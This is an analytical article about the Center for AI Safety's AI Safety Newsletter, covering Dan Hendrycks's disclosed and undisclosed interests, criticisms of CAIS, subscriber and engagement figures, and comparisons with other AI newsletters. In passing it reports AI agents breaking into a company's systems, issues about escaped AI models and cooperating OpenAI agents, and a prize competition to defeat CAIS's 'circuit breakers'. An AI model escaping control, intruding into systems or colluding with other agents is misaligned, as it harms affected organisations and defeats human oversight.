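A third company, Gray Swan AI, caused more controversy. Hendrycks co-founded the company, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. It announced itself in July 2024, while the California legislature was still considering SB 1047. Opponents of the bill argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law that would make developers spend more on safety testing. He responded by giving up his shares, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs.

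After the divestment, Hendrycks could no longer profit from the bill through those shares, but the Action Fund had backed the bill while he still owned them. Even so, the shares are a poor explanation for his politics. He was warning about AI risk before the company existed, and someone who expects AI to cause disasters has an obvious reason both to support safety laws and to start a safety company. The more persuasive complaint is that he should have disclosed the interest prominently from the start.

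AISN #42, #63 and #66 don't mention any of these roles. The omission is minor in #42, which came out about two months after the divestment. It is more serious in #66, where CAIS ranked AI companies' models on safety, because readers of such a ranking would reasonably want to know that its director had been an adviser to xAI. There is no sign that this affected the article, which puts an Anthropic model first for safety and does not discuss xAI's models.

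### Objections to CAIS and to the newsletter

The most common criticism of CAIS concerns its priorities. After the extinction statement, *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that talk of an AI doomsday was distracting from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The editorial was about the public debate that CAIS had helped to start and did not discuss the newsletter.

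CAIS's research partly answers this criticism, since much of it in 2024 dealt with the misuse of existing models. For example, CAIS published 3,668 questions for measuring whether models know things that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also developed "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model as it begins to produce dangerous output, and reported that attackers in a prize competition needed 20,000 attempts to defeat them. Since then, AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, so at least some of the risks that looked speculative in 2023 no longer do. But none of this work is about discrimination or unfair decisions, and critics who care most about those harms could fairly say that CAIS still neglects them.

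Another objection is that a few wealthy donors fund many apparently separate AI safety groups, which then press governments for the same things. The best-known version of this argument came from Politico, which reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that has also supported CAIS, was financing a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both CAIS and the Action Fund, which fits the pattern. Donors also look for people who already agree with them, so shared funding does not prove that the groups take orders. It is still a reason not to count each group's opinion as independent, and the newsletter could tell readers when the organisations it cites have the same funders.

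CAIS's best defence is that it names itself as the publisher in the first line of each issue and openly calls advocacy part of its work. The writers also link to many of their sources, so a sceptical reader can check the bills, polls and company reports. This is a good answer to the charge that the newsletter is propaganda disguised as journalism. It is a weaker answer to the omissions in #63 and #66, because a reader can know that CAIS is an advocacy group without knowing which bills its affiliate has sponsored, and links don't help much when the missing fact is about the publisher.

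There is very little published criticism of the newsletter itself, as distinct from CAIS. The comments under issues #42, #45 and #66 contain no complaints about slant, lobbying or disclosure. One reader of #42 objected to the name of Humanity's Last Exam, a CAIS test of very hard questions, and argued that a real final exam for AI would include tasks such as teaching a course or building a software product. Two readers of #66 wanted to discuss their own theories of AI safety, and those who commented on #45 mostly thanked CAIS. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the coverage is fair, because people who subscribe to a safety newsletter are unlikely to object to its premises and any critics may not read it.

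## Subscribers, readers and comparison with other AI newsletters

The newsletter had over 44,000 subscribers by March 2026, up from about 8,000 at the start of 2024. These figures come from CAIS or from Substack, which hosts the newsletter. They count the addresses that receive it rather than the people who read it.

### How the list grew

The earliest subscriber figure is from December 2023, when Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reported that CAIS's "two newsletters" together had over 7,500 subscribers. The second was presumably the technical ML Safety Newsletter, and CAIS may have counted people twice if they subscribed to both.

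A year later, in #45, the Center for AI Safety reported that the AI Safety Newsletter alone had more than 24,000 subscribers and that the number had tripled during 2024. That implies about 8,000 at the start of the year, slightly more than the "over 7,500" CAIS had just reported for both newsletters together. Rounding could explain the difference, since "over 7,500" could mean 7,900 and "tripled" may be approximate.

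The 44,000 figure comes from the sign-up box on the web version of issue #42, which shows the current total regardless of the issue's age. The Center for AI Safety was advertising "Over 44,000 subscribers" when the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, saved a copy on 20 March 2026.

A stored copy of the AI Safety Newsletter home page dated May 2026 gives a lower figure, "Over 23,000 subscribers", but the text is much more likely to be older than that date. Otherwise, the newsletter would have lost almost half its subscribers in two months. A stored copy of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter page on the Effective Altruism Forum also has text older than its date: it is dated March 2026 but lists an issue from April 2024 as seven days old. A total of 23,000 would fit the autumn of 2024, just before CAIS announced 24,000. The higher March figure is therefore the better one for 2026,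 although a dated count from later in the year would settle the matter.

On these numbers, the newsletter gained about 1,300 subscribers a month in 2024 and about the same over the next fifteen months. The long gaps between issues in the winter of 2025–26 don't seem to have hurt growth much, though subscriptions could have fallen temporarily between two counts so far apart.

### Signs of attention

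The subscriber total includes people who never open the newsletter. Neither of CAIS's annual reviews gives an open rate, the share of recipients who open an email. Even an open rate would be only a rough guide, because some mail programs load images automatically, which can record a message as opened when nobody has looked at it. The subscriber total also leaves out people who read the free web version without subscribing.

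Under the Center for AI Safety's *Terms of Service* (2025), subscribers agree to receive emails about the organisation's other projects as well as the newsletter. A growing list therefore helps CAIS find donors, applicants and supporters, even if many subscribers only skim the news. CAIS promises not to sell or rent their addresses.

Likes on Substack at least require a reader to do something. The twelve issues from June to November 2026 had between 16 and 56 likes each on the Center for AI Safety's archive page, with a median of 31. The median is about one like per 1,400 subscribers, if the list was still at its March size. Most people who read a newsletter never like an issue, so this ratio can't be used to work out the number of readers.

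Likes are more useful for comparing issues. The four most popular of the twelve were #78 to #81, published from August to mid-September. They led with escaped AI models, the OpenAI agents' cooperation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a researcher's resignation over extinction risks. The least popular was #85, on the US midterm elections. Readers may prefer stories about danger to stories about politics, which would give the editors a reason to choose more of them. But #84, with "Hackpocalypse" in its headline, had only 32 likes, and the popular issues came out while the attack on Hugging Face was major news, which may explain their popularity instead. Twelve issues are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

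Likes have probably increased over the years. Issue #42 had six when the Longterm Wiki saved its copy, almost eighteen months after publication. Reletter, a directory of newsletters for advertisers, recorded 17 to 24 likes for issues #46 to #49 in early 2025. *AI Safety Newsletter #51* (2025) had five, although that count may date from soon after publication. Comments remain rare. Among the twelve recent issues, #81 had the most, with eight.

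By contrast, the newsletter's scores on the Effective Altruism Forum fell during 2023. The first five issues, posted in April and May, received between 35 and 60 points each. Later issues that year received between 7 and 32, with a median of 15. The forum gives established members' votes more weight, so 60 points may represent far fewer than 60 people. The Center for AI Safety's post of the extinction statement received 427 points, about seven times as many as the newsletter's highest-scoring issue.

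Scores stayed low in the first months of 2024. The highest was 27, for #31, which covered California's new bill, SB 1047, and #35 received 14 that May. Yet subscriptions tripled that year. Either most of the new subscribers came from outside the forum, or forum members had started reading the newsletter by email instead of through the posts. Either way, forum votes are a poor measure of the newsletter's later popularity.

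Audience data for the audio edition is even scarcer. On Castbox, a podcast app, the Center for AI Safety's feed had eight subscribers and 45 plays in about 2024. CAIS directs listeners to Spotify and Apple Podcasts, which are much larger, so the Castbox figures are almost useless for estimating the total audience. The podcast directory that listed 78 episodes has no listener numbers.

### Intended and actual readers

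CAIS has described the newsletter's readers in several ways. In its 2023 review, it wrote that the public needs accurate information on AI safety and that its newsletters aim to provide it. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical AI safety research, it describes the newsletter as "written for a general audience". Its job advertisement for the newsletter's editor, posted on Built In, lists the readers as researchers, policymakers, practitioners and concerned citizens, but a few lines later CAIS asks for someone who can find the best stories "for an AI safety audience".

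These are the people CAIS wants to reach. CAIS's published totals don't divide subscribers by occupation or country, so it's impossible to tell from them how many subscribers are policymakers. The advertisement doesn't mention journalists.

The available evidence of CAIS's influence on politicians concerns its other work, although a list of 44,000 people interested in AI safety probably includes some congressional aides or reporters. In its 2023 review, CAIS said that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had responded to the extinction statement and that the president of the European Commission had quoted it in full. In July 2024, over 100 people, including several members of Congress, attended the launch event in Washington, where Senator Brian Schatz and Representative French Hill gave speeches. CAIS described these successes at length, but when it discussed the newsletter in its 2024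 review, it only gave the subscriber total, thanked readers and promised to keep supporting them. If CAIS had known of a senator who relied on the newsletter, it would have had good reason to mention it there.

Better evidence would be legislative testimony, an official report or a news story that cites the newsletter as a source. A single citation would show only that one person had used one issue. Regular reading is harder to document because an aide who learns of a bill from the newsletter will normally cite the bill itself.

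The few readers who can be identified are close to the field. One commenter on #45 had taken CAIS's online course. Another comment, with a link to the company's website, came from Datumo, which sells tools for evaluating AI models. The Longterm Wiki cites #42 on one of its pages and gives the issue a credibility rating of four out of five, the same rating it gives anything CAIS publishes. Its summary says the newsletter "likely analyzes" the effects of the veto, which suggests that the person or program that wrote it had not read the issue.

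CAIS itself recommends a similar group of newsletters to its Substack subscribers. Of the four, two are its own, one is from the campaign group ControlAI, and the fourth is the EU AI Act Newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

### Other newsletters on AI

The table compares the newsletter with five others that cover some of the same news. The last column lists interests that could affect each newsletter's coverage.

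| Newsletter | Publisher | Frequency | Main readership sought | Stake in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | CAIS, a donor-funded charity | About every two weeks | General readers | Sister organisation lobbies |
| Future of Life Institute Newsletter | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Monthly | General readers and supporters | Publisher campaigns for AI laws |
| Transformer | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit | Two or three emails a week | Decision makers | Editor once worked in effective altruism |
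| Import AI | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Roughly weekly | People who follow AI research | Anthropic lobbies on AI rules |
| Zvi Mowshowitz's AI posts | Mowshowitz, an independent blogger | Weekly, with extra posts | Readers who want detail | Author argues openly for safety rules |
| policy.ai | Georgetown University research centre | About every two weeks | People who work on policy | Centre publishes policy research |

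The closest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, which is larger. The institute claimed over 43,000 subscribers in December 2024 (Future of Life Institute, 2024) and over 70,000 a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Wrapping up 2025*, 2025). One page of its website gives both "40,000+" and "70,000+", and the lower number is probably left over from 2024. The institute's total for December 2025 is about 1.6 times CAIS's for March 2026, but each organisation counts its own list, and they may not remove inactive addresses equally often.

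The two differ more in tone. CAIS summarised President Trump's order against state AI laws rather drily in #67. The institute called the same order "legally dubious" and printed a long statement from its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, who called it "a gift for Silicon Valley oligarchs". The institute also described New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as "a huge win". This language makes the institute's position obvious. CAIS's quieter style is more informative about what an order or bill contains, but makes the publisher's interest easier to overlook.

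The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also has much more about its publisher than CAIS's does. Its December 2025 issue began with the institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts graded eight companies, and then covered contest winners, grants and podcast episodes. In autumn 2026 the institute devoted an edition to an assembly it had held in Washington. Its newsletter is more useful than CAIS's to readers who want to join the campaign, apply for a fellowship or enter a competition. The institute also publishes separate newsletters on subjects such as autonomous weapons and European AI law.

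Transformer is a news organisation that aims to give "decision makers" the information they need to anticipate and steer the effects of AI, according to its About page. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, previously worked at the Economist and was also head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre promotes effective altruism, and the Effective Altruism Forum carried the first issues of CAIS's newsletter. Transformer is therefore fairly close to the AI safety community, but its reporters find stories as well as summarise them. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* page lists reporters' contact details for confidential sources and promises to protect the sources' identities. Transformer also has a project called the AI Campaign Finance Tracker, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Transformer* entry.

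This kind of work is expensive, which helps to explain why much AI news reaches readers through digests. In *38.4*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed Hashim about the limited resources of AI journalism and the gap between journalists' and researchers' views of the technology. A digest like CAIS's needs only one editor and some help from colleagues, but it depends on other people's reporting. Transformer publishes both original stories and a weekly briefing. Two of its posts in spring 2026 had 45 and 25 likes, according to Reletter's *Transformer*, both within the range for CAIS's newsletter later that year. That suggests similar visible enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that the two have similar numbers of readers.

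The remaining three suit readers with more specific needs. Import AI offers the judgment of someone inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, on which research matters, so it is not an independent source on that company. Mowshowitz quotes documents and opponents at length, as in the post on the SB 1047 veto, so readers can check the argument against the original words. The posts take time to read, since they often run to many thousands of words. policy.ai is better for following what governments do about AI in general, including measures that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

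CAIS's newsletter is the easiest of the six for a beginner because its issues are short and explain a few stories in ordinary language. A reader who wants original reporting or a fuller account of the opposing case will also need one of the others.
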